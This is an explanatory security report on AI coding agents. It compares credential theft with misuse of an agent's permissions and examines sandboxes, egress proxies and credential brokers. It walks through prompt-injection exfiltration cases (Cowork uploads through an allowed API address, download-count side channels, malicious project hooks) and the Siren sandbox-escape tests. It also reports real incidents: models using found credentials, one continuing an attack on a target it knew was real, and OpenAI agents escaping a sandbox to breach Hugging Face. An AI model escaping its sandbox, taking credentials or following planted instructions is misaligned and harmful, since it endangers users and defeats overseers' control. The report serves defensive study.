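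In a campaign called Gheist, attackers use stolen GitHub tokens to expose more secrets. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found more than 13,500 malicious branches (separate lines of changes to a project) from over 850 compromised accounts. The attackers' software finds every repository that a token can reach and adds an automated job that exposes the repository's other secrets, which may include credentials for the live systems of the company that owns it.

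In enterprise organisations, the software also switched between the tokens of several users and automation accounts within minutes and copied private repositories. Hours later, someone used cloud credentials from one affected organisation to list the contents of its AWS secret store. Wiz doesn't say how that person got the credentials, so they may not have come from Gheist. Still, a stolen GitHub token can lead to a key that works in AWS, whereas a hijacked agent with access only to GitHub could not have looked there.

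Wiz could reconstruct the campaign because the software identified itself by the same name in its requests, and GitHub's audit logs kept records of jobs the attackers had deleted. Gheist is evidence of what people do with stolen tokens, but nothing in the report links the original thefts to AI agents.

Repairing the damage also takes longer after a theft. Deleting the malicious branches doesn't make the exposed secrets safe again. Wiz advises affected organisations to revoke the stolen tokens and replace every secret that an exposed repository could use.

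Some stolen keys can cost their owner a lot of money even if they give the thief no other access. The credentials in Comment and Control included keys for Anthropic's and Google's models, which a thief can use to run up charges. METR lost $600,000 in AI credits when someone stole its API key.

### What misuse needs that theft doesn't

An attacker who steals a credential needs the agent only until the credential gets out, but one who misuses the agent's permissions needs it running for the whole attack. In the GitHub MCP demonstration, for example, the user first had to ask about the issues, and in GitLost, a person or program had to assign the issue.

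The agent also needs the permissions and tools to carry out a planted request. Noma could get a private file because the workflow had both a token for the private repository and a way to publish comments. Without the token, the request would have failed even if the model had obeyed it. In Comment and Control, by contrast, the agents might find credentials for services they had no tools to use, and those credentials would be just as valuable to a thief.

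Misusing an agent's permissions also requires the model to comply for longer than stealing a credential does. If the attacker wants a second file, the agent must read it and find a way to send it. Each step is another chance for the model to refuse or for a monitoring program to detect the attack. mcp.directory recommends an alert whenever an agent reads a repository other than the one that triggered its job, which would have caught GitLost. The issue-sorting agent reads other repositories every day, so its operator would need a more specific alert.

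An attacker also has to leak less text to steal a token than to copy a private repository through comments. Suppose the repository contains 10 million characters and a comment holds 50,000. Copying it would take 200 comments, and GitHub's default limit is one comment per run. A token is usually short enough to fit in a single comment, and the attacker can then use it to download the repository directly.

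This limit works well against copying in bulk. It does little if the valuable information fits in a paragraph, such as news of an unannounced acquisition or a description of an unpatched security flaw. It also does nothing against harmful changes, because an agent can delete a database or approve a payment with one short request. The Next Web mentions attackers who convinced a purchasing agent that it could approve orders of up to $500,000, when its real limit was $10,000. The agent approved $5 million in fraudulent orders. The article doesn't name the company, so this is hard to check, but such a fraud doesn't require a stolen credential.

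Misuse is easier for the attacker in one respect, because it works even against an agent that holds no readable secrets. Anthropic, GitHub and Docker now try to build their agents this way. As more companies adopt brokers, theft through agents should become rarer, and attackers will have more reason to turn to misuse. A company also can't undo the disclosure of private data by replacing a key.

Theft does more damage per credential, but misuse is possible in more places, so which one does more harm overall depends on how often each happens.

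### Counting both kinds of incident

Judging by confirmed losses so far, stolen credentials seem to have done more harm. METR lost credits through an agent's key, and attackers used AWS keys they found in prompts. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its GitHub repositories after attackers planted malware there. According to one group of researchers, the malware was built to collect people's credentials when they opened it in AI coding tools. The GitHub MCP attack and GitLost, which misused permissions, were both demonstrations on the researchers' own data.

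But theft is easier to detect. A service may detect a token being used from a new place, and a company will notice a large bill. In a misuse, the agent uses its own token to make a request that the company has allowed. If a paragraph of private code were copied into a public reply, the company might never find out. The shortage of reported cases could mean that misuse is rare or that companies rarely recognise it.

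Existing incident databases don't settle which does more harm. The AI Incident Database includes a report on Invariant Labs' demonstration, although the exposed account was set up for the test. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, covers a flaw that could leak both source code and credentials. The explanation for its classification refers to "a significant risk of harm". A count of entries would therefore mix demonstrations with losses, and some entries would involve both stolen credentials and misused permissions.

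The expert ratings by Kenney and colleagues aren't incident counts either. A useful incident report would record whether a credential leaked, whether anyone used it afterwards, whether the agent itself carried out the harmful action, and how much money was lost, including the cost of investigating and replacing keys. Investigators could then classify the loss as misuse if it would have happened even if the agent had been unable to read its credentials.

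Frequency and cost need separate estimates. Suppose 1,000 companies had 20 thefts in a year, averaging $50,000 each, and 200 misuses, averaging $2,000 each. Misuse would be ten times as common, but theft would cost $1 million in total and misuse $400,000. A single loss as large as METR's would add $600,000 to either total, so a survey of a few companies could easily give the wrong answer.

GitHub is in a good position to measure how often agents' credentials are stolen and how often their permissions are misused, because it issues the tokens and publishes the comments. It could count how often someone uses an agent's token from outside the agent's environment. It could also find runs in which an agent read a private repository and then wrote to a public one, and have reviewers check a random sample for private text. Both counts would cover the same agents, so their rates would be comparable.

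With an organisation's consent, researchers could get some of the same information by placing a traceable fake token and a traceable fake document where its agents can read them, then watching for either to appear or be used elsewhere. They would need a lot of agents. If one agent in 1,000 lost its token each year, a year-long trial with 10,000 agents would average ten thefts, and a count of ten is compatible with a true average from about five to 18. If the trial found ten stolen tokens and 20 leaked documents, the difference could still be due to chance.

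## Does the boundary around the executor hold under attack?

A broker protects a credential only if the agent's code can't get around it. The same is true of tool gateways and policy checks, so all three depend on a sandbox to contain that code. Both attackers and models have found ways out, often without breaking the sandbox itself.

The boundary usually has three parts. The first is an isolation layer, which separates a program from the rest of the machine. Anthropic uses a different one in each of its main products. The claude.ai website runs code in gVisor, which puts a substitute for the operating system's core between the program and the real core. Claude Code uses restrictions built into the user's operating system. Claude Cowork uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a program called a hypervisor keeps separate from the real one.

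The second part is egress control, which limits the outside addresses a program may contact and what it may send there. The third is the harness, which decides what runs and whether it runs inside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides this for each command, so a persuasive injection or a tired user's approval can cause a command to run outside the sandbox. Cowork's first version had no component that could allow this.

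### A permitted address can be a way out

Code in Cowork's virtual machine could contact only the addresses on an allowlist, which included `api.anthropic.com` because Cowork needs Anthropic's API. Two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that an attacker could use this address to steal files.

In the attack, a malicious file in the folder that the user had shared with Cowork contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to that account. The proxy that enforced the allowlist let the upload through because it went to an approved address. Keeping the user's own credentials outside the virtual machine didn't prevent the upload because the attacker had supplied a key.

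Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that address, whereas it had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. The API that runs Claude also accepts file uploads to any customer's account, so allowing calls to Claude also allowed those uploads. Likewise, if the issue-sorting agent may contact the code host, an attacker could supply a token and have the agent copy private code into the attacker's own repository there.

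Anthropic closed the gap with a second proxy, which inspects requests to the Anthropic API and passes only those that carry the token issued to that virtual machine for the session.

| Request from the virtual machine | Checking the address only | Checking the session token too |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork's normal call to Anthropic's API | Allowed | Allowed |
| Upload to the same API with an attacker's key | Allowed | Blocked |
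| Request to an address that isn't on the list | Blocked | Blocked |

The new proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch something from another address. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's request. But only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would survive an attacker taking full control of the virtual machine, and a proxy inside it is presumably not one of those two.

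CapSeal, the prototype broker described earlier, applies a broader version of this rule by refusing any authorization header the agent supplies. Either rule would stop the issue-sorting agent from using a stranger's token, but not from misusing the company's own token.

Anthropic had an earlier chance to fix the problem. In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described an attack on Claude's ability to run code that used the same upload route. Anthropic closed the report, then acknowledged on 30 October that closing it was a mistake. About 11 weeks later, PromptArmor published its disclosure and described the flaws as known but unresolved.

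Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages had two other faults in its handling of trusted sites. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), weak checking of web addresses allowed automatic requests to domains that an attacker controlled. The trusted list also included all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models, so Claude Code approved every page there without asking the user. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the public catalogue entry for this second flaw, explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, so planted instructions could make the agent encode data in the pattern of files it fetched.

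The agent sent nothing directly to the attacker, who could read the data from the public download counts. So a rule that lets an agent fetch pages but not upload anything may still leave a way to send data out. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163.

### Settings that run before anyone has agreed to them

Coding agents read settings from the project they work on, and a stranger may have written those settings. Claude Code therefore asks its user whether to trust a folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that ran code before the user had agreed.

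In the simplest case, a developer downloads a repository to review a proposed change. The repository's settings define a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point. Claude Code read the settings at startup and ran the attacker's command before asking the developer whether to trust the repository. The attack didn't go through the model, so even a model that resisted every injection would not have stopped it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists a flaw of this kind with a severity of 8.7 out of 10.

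Anthropic fixed this by leaving a project's settings unread until the user accepts the folder. It advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from the same computer as suspiciously as a request from the internet.

Google's Gemini CLI had a similar flaw in automated jobs, where no user is present to approve the project folder. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which rates the flaw's severity 10 out of 10, the program trusted the folder automatically and loaded settings from it. Someone who submitted a malicious change for review could therefore get the job to run their code. Since version 0.39.1, the operator has to mark the folder as trusted first.

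That repair still relies heavily on the operator. Under the advisory, the operator should set a variable that marks the folder as trusted, but should first make the workflow safer if the job handles strangers' work. Some automated jobs lose their settings after the update, and an operator in a hurry may set the variable without doing the safety work.

### Safe steps that add up to a leak

Elad Meged of Novee Security, which builds AI agents for finding security weaknesses, disclosed flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in July 2026. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that he attacked each company's own repository in its default configuration, ruling out the kind of careless setup that commenters had been able to blame for GitLost.

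| Product | Assumption that failed | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action, first finding | An option for Git that looked like harmless text would be treated as text | Git ran a program the attacker chose | Anthropic removed the agent's access to a command shell |
| Claude Code Action, second finding | Commands that only read are safe to approve automatically | The agent gave away secrets it had read | Anthropic patched it |
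| Claude Code Action, third finding | Every page on an approved site is safe to fetch | Secrets left through Hugging Face's download counts | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163 |
| Gemini CLI | Removing secrets from a program's environment hides them from it | The program read them from the process that had started it | Google redesigned how the agent decides what to trust |
| Codex CLI | Files in a shared workspace are trustworthy | Instructions saved in one stage controlled a later stage with more privileges | OpenAI split the stages into isolated jobs |

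Google's advisory also covers a fault in the mode that approves tool calls automatically. An operator could list the commands the agent was allowed to run, but in this mode the program let it run any command. The updated version enforces the list.

In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism". The flaws were in how the harness decided what to trust and how those decisions combined. For example, it's reasonable to approve a command that only reads a file, but if the agent also publishes its output by default, as many do, a stranger can read the file.

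Reviewing each tool separately would miss dangers that arise only when an agent uses one tool after another. An agent with 20 approved tools has 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs of different tools, and only one of those pairs might be dangerous. Longer sequences add many more combinations.

The Codex flaw is a warning for companies that divide work between agents. Suppose the issue-sorting agent saves notes in a shared folder, and a nightly job with permission to change code reads them. A stranger could then leave instructions for the nightly job by filing an issue. Anthropic expects more such attacks as agents keep more memory between sessions, because an agent that saves planted text reloads it each time it starts.

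Meged recommends checking trust again when a program uses something, instead of relying on an earlier label such as "read-only". CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from, does this for data by checking its labels before every tool call. Cowork needs a similar precaution for files, because a folder the user has shared can contain a link to a file elsewhere on the computer. It has to follow the link first and then check whether the real location is permitted.

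Anthropic paid a bounty for the findings in each round. Each patch closed the hole it targeted, so Meged doesn't consider the patches lazy, but each also showed where to look next. A bounty for a single bug can lead the vendor to treat the problem as solved when the underlying weakness remains.

### Credentials that the machine hands out

A sandbox that starts with no credentials may still be able to get one from the cloud metadata service of the machine it runs on. The assumption that the owner chose all the software on the machine does not hold here. An attacker who controls the agent's code could use that credential to act with whatever role the owner gave the machine.

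In tests of both Anthropic's hosted sandboxes and Corvic's vault, the metadata services were unreachable. Those results don't apply to a sandbox a company builds itself on an ordinary cloud machine. The company has to block the sandbox's access to the metadata address, and should also give the machine a role with as few permissions as possible in case the block fails.

A GitHub Actions job can request an OIDC token from GitHub, a signed statement of which repository and workflow the job belongs to, and exchange it for access to another service. The owner doesn't have to store a long-lived key, but code that an attacker runs inside the job may be able to get the token too.

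*Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's GitHub Action that exposed OIDC tokens. GMO Flatt Security, which disclosed the flaw in June 2026, found that an attacker with no account on the project could steal these tokens and other secrets, and push malicious code to repositories that used the vulnerable workflow. An operator can reduce this risk by running the agent in a job that isn't allowed to request OIDC tokens and moving any step that needs one to a separate job.

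### When the model goes outside without being attacked

A model can also cross the boundary because something outside would help it finish its task. Anthropic designed its test in weakened sandboxes, mentioned earlier, to measure this. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains how Anthropic now runs such tests on new models before release.

Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes Siren, a test with more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes, which range from light separation to full virtual machines. Each sandbox has a flaw that is easy to find, so the test measures whether a model will leave rather than whether it has the skill to. The model gets a routine maintenance task, which is sometimes impossible to finish from inside. A credential, an important file or an imitation web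 service outside the sandbox would help with the task. Some prompts stress urgency or ask for a thorough search, but AI judges removed any that gave permission to leave.

The researchers recorded whether the model looked or tried to look outside, whether it used what it found, and whether that use was misaligned. They counted a use as misaligned if no reasonable reading of the scenario would allow it.

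| Model | Used credentials or files from outside | Misaligned use |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

The first column comes from Help Net Security's report on the release of Mythos 5.2. That report gives a slightly larger number of scenarios, so the two columns may not be exactly comparable. The range in the second column covers the three newest models in the table and Haiku 5.5.

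Those four models still looked outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Looking can be harmful because a password in a file the model opens enters its context, even if the model never uses it.

The newer models may have behaved well because they suspected a test. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, they mentioned this possibility in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. We can work out how much this could matter at most. Suppose a model voiced suspicion in 67% of scenarios, had a misaligned-use rate of 1.6%, and never misbehaved when it voiced suspicion. Its rate in the remaining scenarios would be

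1.6% ÷ 33% ≈ 4.8%.

That is still far below Mythos 5's 25.8%, so the suspicion that models voiced can't explain most of the improvement. But a model might suspect it is being tested without saying so, and the researchers could not determine whether the newer models' caution came from suspicion or training.

Anthropic warns that Siren's rates don't estimate how often models leave their sandboxes in real use, because the scenarios are deliberately tempting and the models ran without the safeguards that customers get. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports a case outside Siren, in which the model exploited a sandbox flaw during external testing to read files beyond the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

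Models went outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the researchers described it and gave them six rules, including a ban on using credentials that weren't part of the task. Even then, the newest models went outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, and Mythos 5 did so in nearly a quarter. A tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox also reduced the rate, by 7 to 33 percentage points. An operator can easily add both measures, but they only make a model less likely to exploit a flaw in the sandbox.

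### Credentials that models found for themselves

In May 2026, the testing company Irregular evaluated Google's Gemini in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access but did. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Gemini found credentials for two real companies in public repositories and used them to get into the companies' systems. In a third test, it guessed a real company's password.

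Google says the model thought the sites were part of the test and stopped in all three cases. Irregular told affected AI companies about the problem in late July. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying it has since fixed all known issues on its side.

According to a commentary in SC Media, two of these cases were failures to revoke leaked credentials, since anyone who found the credentials could have used them. That explains why the logins succeeded, but the credentials' owners had no part in the test, and working egress control would have protected them even if they had not revoked their keys.

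Anthropic's models reached real systems through the same kind of mistake. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. The prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, so it mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which a security company's scanner ran. The model collected the company's credentials and used them to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic says it later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first review had missed.

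In the most serious of the first three incidents, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic thinks more advanced models may respond better, but cautions that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish this.

A broker can limit the use of the credentials it holds, but it has no control over a password that the agent finds on the internet. To know what an agent can do, an operator has to count the credentials the agent could find as well as those it was given.

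OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July during an evaluation of their ability to exploit security flaws, with their usual refusals reduced. This incident is a harder test of the boundary because egress control was in place. The models could install software packages only through a proxy, a commercial product called Artifactory that OpenAI hosted itself (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI's technical report describes how the boundary failed:

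1. In June, agents used a shared credential, which OpenAI had given them for installing packages, together with a flaw in the proxy to gain administrator rights over it.
2. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI took the compromised proxy offline, removed the shared credential from new tasks and blocked the vulnerable functions. Testing resumed on 7 July.
3. From 8 July, agents used a different flaw in the proxy software to reach the internet.
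4. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect to the internet, but it then got out through the proxy.
5. Agents found Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet and used them, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to take over part of its infrastructure.

As with Cowork, the network controls blocked disallowed addresses, but the agents got out through an allowed service. One of Hugging Face's own weaknesses was also familiar: it kept production credentials in the environment of a server that processed strangers' files, and an agent got the server to disclose them.

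### Did the standard parts hold?

Anthropic concludes that the standard tools in its products held, including the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp (a Linux feature that limits which operating system functions a program can call). It attributes the failures to the parts it built around them, such as its custom allowlist proxy. It recommends established isolation tools because they have survived far more attacks than anything a company is likely to build itself.

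Most of the failures above fit this account. The early-trust flaws were in the code that loads settings, and Novee's findings concerned the harness. In the incidents with Irregular, the test environment had an open path to the internet, so nobody had to break an isolation tool.

OpenAI's incident fits Anthropic's conclusion less well. Artifactory is an established product with many users, and agents found several serious flaws in it within weeks. Two of the agents took control of the machine outside their sandbox, so at least one layer of isolation failed, either because of a software flaw or because of how OpenAI had set it up. Anthropic published its conclusion in May, before that incident and before an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 get through a sandbox.

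A component's record is also an imperfect measure of its security, because attackers usually take the easiest route. If a custom proxy lets files out, nobody needs to attack the hypervisor, so the hypervisor's clean record partly reflects a lack of attempts in these products. As companies repair their proxies, more attackers will probably turn to the isolation layer, and they will have more capable models to help them.

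How much a component does for the agent seems to matter more than who wrote it. A hypervisor offers the code inside it a fairly small set of operations. A package proxy has to accept and interpret many kinds of request and fetch things from the internet, so it has more places for a mistake and gives an attacker more access if it's compromised. A credential broker is similar, so it's safer if it supports only a few kinds of request. This is another advantage of tool gateways over placeholder proxies.

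For the issue-sorting agent, that would mean a sandbox with no route to the internet and a gateway that offers only two operations: searching the chosen repositories and proposing a comment. The agent couldn't use a stranger's token, because neither operation would accept one.

### Testing the whole boundary

Researchers have begun to measure how well models can break out of the isolation layer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces SandboxEscapeBench. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, by Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, uses it to test whether a model can escape from containers like Docker's. But most of the known failures were in proxies, settings and the connections between components, which a test of containers alone would miss.

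A better test would cover a whole product as customers receive it. Testers would put traceable fake credentials outside the sandbox, give a capable model full control inside it and tell the model to retrieve the credentials. After each success, they would record which component failed, repair it and start again. If Anthropic is right, the custom parts should account for most of the failures even after several rounds of repairs have closed the easy routes. Testers should spend similar effort on each component, because those tested less would look safer simply from having fewer recorded failures.

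Egress control needs its own test. For every address on the allowlist, testers could open an account with the service behind it and try to send a fake document to that account from inside the sandbox. This test would have exposed the flaw in Cowork before its release. Testers should also check for indirect signals that outsiders can read, such as download counts.

Outsiders can test the boundary properly only if they know how the product is supposed to work. Willison (2026) complains that sandbox products rarely have thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He praises Anthropic's account of its own designs as an exception.

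To find out how often models leave a sandbox when nobody is attacking, a company could put fake credentials just outside the sandboxes its staff use every day. The models would be doing real work, so they would have less reason to suspect a test. If none touched a fake credential in 3,000 independent sessions, the company could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%.

The same result would be much less reassuring about attacks, because someone who finds a flaw in a proxy may be able to exploit it every time. Testers should therefore also report how much time and money it took to find each new flaw after the previous one was fixed.

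## What separation costs, and the risk of storing every credential in one place

Even if the boundary around the executor holds, an attacker can attack the broker's credential store. A break-in exposes one company if that company stores its own tokens, but can expose hundreds of customers if a vendor stores tokens for them all. Brokers also break some tools and hide activity from security software, and people who run into these problems may bypass the broker.

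### Break-ins at Hugging Face and Drift

Hugging Face lets people publish small AI applications called Spaces and store the keys that each one needs. Its 2024 *Space secrets leak disclosure* reported unauthorised access to the Spaces platform and said the company suspected that some of the stored secrets had been accessed. Hugging Face revoked some of its own tokens that were among them. It could not revoke keys issued by other companies, so it advised users to replace theirs.

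No model disclosed a secret in the Hugging Face incident. The company did not say how many secrets were involved and reported no misuse, so Kenney and colleagues conclude only that a hosted AI platform detected access to its secret store and treated the keys in it as potentially exposed.

The losses in the August 2025 attack on Drift were much clearer. Drift is a chatbot for company websites, owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, and Salesloft held the OAuth tokens for those connections.

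According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 August until at least 18 August, the attacker exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts and searched it for AWS keys, passwords and other credentials. The attacker also used stolen tokens to access a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

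Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a detailed account. The attacker first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and studied it for several days. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had pasted credentials into some of those cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens there. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had used them.

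The attacker didn't need to trick the chatbot, so hiding the tokens from its model would have made no difference. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that customers had in effect extended their trust to Salesloft's cloud, although most probably saw Drift as just an approved Salesforce app. It also argues that Salesloft had made its AWS environment depend on GitHub's security by keeping deployment secrets on GitHub. In early September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into AWS or why the tokens were stored there.

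Storing the credentials in one place made recovery both easier and harder. Salesloft invalidated every affected OAuth token by replacing the keys it managed centrally, whereas customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke those themselves. But Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, three days after the theft from Cloudflare, and Cloudflare heard about the attack only on 23 August. Customers also lost the service from 5 to 16 September, when Salesloft took Drift offline.

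The receiving services might have prevented much of the damage by accepting Drift's tokens only from its known IP addresses. Salesloft says that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known list of addresses, and the attacker's requests came from others, so the stolen tokens would have failed there. An attacker who can send requests through the vendor's own systems could still get past this restriction.

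### What the LiteLLM attacker obtained

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets programs use many companies' models through one interface, and it can run as a gateway that holds the keys for all of them. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a publishing token exposed through a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its release process.

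According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions searched the machines that installed them for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent what they found to the attacker. The attacker did not break into a central store of LiteLLM customers' keys. LiteLLM's hosted service was unaffected, as was its official Docker image, which uses fixed versions of its components and so never fetched the malicious packages.

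The scale is uncertain because neither PyPI nor LiteLLM gives a number of stolen secrets, and PyPI's count of more than 119,000 downloads may include repeated downloads by automated systems. They also disagree about how long the versions were available. LiteLLM reports about 40 minutes, a figure its founders, Dholakia and Jaff, repeat in *Security Townhall Updates*. PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes, with the first complaint arriving after 79 minutes. PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI received the complaints and imposed the quarantine.

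| Incident | What the attacker reached | What the attacker obtained | Known later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 2024 | Stored secrets for Spaces | Possibly some of the secrets | None reported |
| Drift, 2025 | Drift's AWS environment | OAuth tokens for customers' connections | Theft of data from many customers |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | The right to publish on PyPI | Secrets on machines that installed the package | No count published |

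Risk is also concentrated when many companies depend on the same software, as with LiteLLM. Even if each company runs its own broker, they can all install the same malicious update at about the same time. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that blocks package versions released less than, say, three days ago, which would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM. A cooldown can also delay urgent security fixes, so the operator needs a way to let those through.

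### Credentials outside a central store leak too

A company that avoids a central store still has to keep its credentials somewhere, and spreading them out doesn't by itself make them safe. Kenney and colleagues cite GitGuardian's finding that 4.61% of the 69.6 million public GitHub repositories it scanned, or about 3.2 million, contained at least one secret. Some of those secrets may no longer have worked, and the figure isn't a yearly rate of theft.

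A broker can also serve a single user or company. Docker's broker runs on the user's computer, and Anthropic's customers can run a proxy for sandboxes they host themselves. These arrangements keep credentials from the agent without putting them in a store that also holds other companies' keys. They still concentrate risk, but on a smaller scale. For example, a service secret in Docker's store is available to all of the user's sandboxes by default, although the user can limit it to one.

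Tests of brokers seldom examine the credential store. Kenney and colleagues probed Corvic's vault from inside the sandbox, but state that they did not verify its encryption, the separation between customers, administrators' access, or whether its audit logs were complete. A weakness in any of these could help an attacker like the one who stole from Drift.

### Who may use a stored credential?

A person can sometimes use a credential without being able to read it. By June 2026, Anthropic was warning customers that any API key for a workspace works with every vault in that workspace. Someone who steals such a key can't retrieve the secrets, but can start an agent with any of the vaults and tell it what to do. If 200 employees each have a vault with five credentials in the workspace, a thief with one leaked key can use all 1,000.

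In its April review, Pluto Security found that the same key also gave access to every agent, session and event log in the workspace. Anthropic offered no way to give developers different rights within a workspace, so Pluto Security advises treating the key like a production database password. A company can limit the damage by putting teams in separate workspaces.

Programming mistakes can also give an agent the wrong person's access. A developer can label a vault with a user's identifier, but the label is only for record-keeping. If a session includes several vaults with a credential for the same service, Anthropic's system uses the first match. If an application mistakenly lists Alice's vault before Bob's in Bob's session, Bob's agent would act as Alice. In a session with several agents, every agent set up to use a service can use the credentials for it.

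The broker therefore has to check who is asking as well as hide the secret, or it becomes another confused deputy. A company can add this check in its own application:

1. The user signs in to the application, which is the only program that holds the workspace key.
2. The application looks up that user's vault in its own records and ignores any vault named in the request.
3. It starts a session with that vault alone and logs who asked for it.

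The issue-sorting agent has no signed-in user, because a stranger's issue starts it. Its access has to depend on the job instead. The application could limit runs started by public issues to one vault that holds only the token for that work.

Other products divide access differently. OpenAI has separate permissions for viewing vaults and for changing them. These limit who can manage credentials, but they don't by themselves restrict whose credentials an agent may use. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* describes an agent for team chat whose identity belongs to a channel. Anyone in the channel can use the agent by default, and administrators can limit its access to what the least-privileged member should have. This limit prevents a junior employee from reaching the directors' files through the agent, but the directors can't use it for those files in that channel either.

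### Services and tools that don't fit

The FRED connector that Kenney and colleagues tested put its key in a header instead of the web address, and failed without leaking it. That is the right way to fail for security, but the user got no data. Kenney and colleagues suggest testing each connector against its provider's rules.

Even with correct settings, neither Anthropic's nor Docker's method seems to suit a service like FRED, which takes its key in the web address. Anthropic can replace placeholders in a request's headers or body but lists no option for the address, and Docker now limits its custom secrets to chosen headers. A developer could write a small tool outside the sandbox to make the request, but would then have to maintain it.

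Command-line tools are easier to support if they send their key unchanged in a web request. Anthropic says its placeholders work with most such tools, including those for Notion and Sentry. If a tool checks its key's format at startup, Docker lets the user choose a placeholder that matches the expected format. A matching format doesn't help if the tool calculates a signature from the key.

Keeping secrets out of responses can also break tools. When a request uses a custom secret, Docker masks any copies it finds in the response, including several encoded forms, which can leave the response unreadable to the tool. The proxy also returns an error instead of passing on a partial response, so a tool that tries to resume a large download could fail. Docker still can't guarantee that a secret stays hidden, because a service might split it between fields.

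These failures can turn into security problems. Anthropic doesn't test a credential before a session starts, and a bad one produces an error without stopping the session. The agent may then look for another way to get access, as some models did in Anthropic's sandbox tests. A person may do the same, like the employee who created a new token when an assistant couldn't read Confluence. Operators should therefore count failed requests and test each connection before giving it to users.

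### How GitHub gave agents their tools without its secrets

GitHub describes keeping agents free of secrets as "a fundamental trade-off between security and utility". As a compromise, it gives coding agents the read-only view of the host's files, with selected folders hidden. GitHub limits the agent to this view by starting it in a "chroot jail", which makes one folder look like the top of the file system.

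The reverse approach, exposing only the files on an approved list, would be safer when somebody forgets an entry. A compiler missing from the approved list causes an error that a developer will notice, but a password file missing from a list of files to hide stays exposed without causing an error. An approved list would also break more builds and take more time to maintain.

### What security software can't see

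Many companies install endpoint detection software on staff computers to watch for attacks. When they evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic explains that the isolation that confines Claude to its virtual machine also blocks the software. From outside, the whole virtual machine looks like one process. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

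A broker restores some visibility because every authenticated request passes through it. GitHub records network destinations at the firewall, model requests at the model proxy and tool calls at the gateway. It also records when something in the agent's container reads sensitive environment variables. Together, these logs let investigators reconstruct most of a run, and code in the sandbox can't easily alter records kept outside it.

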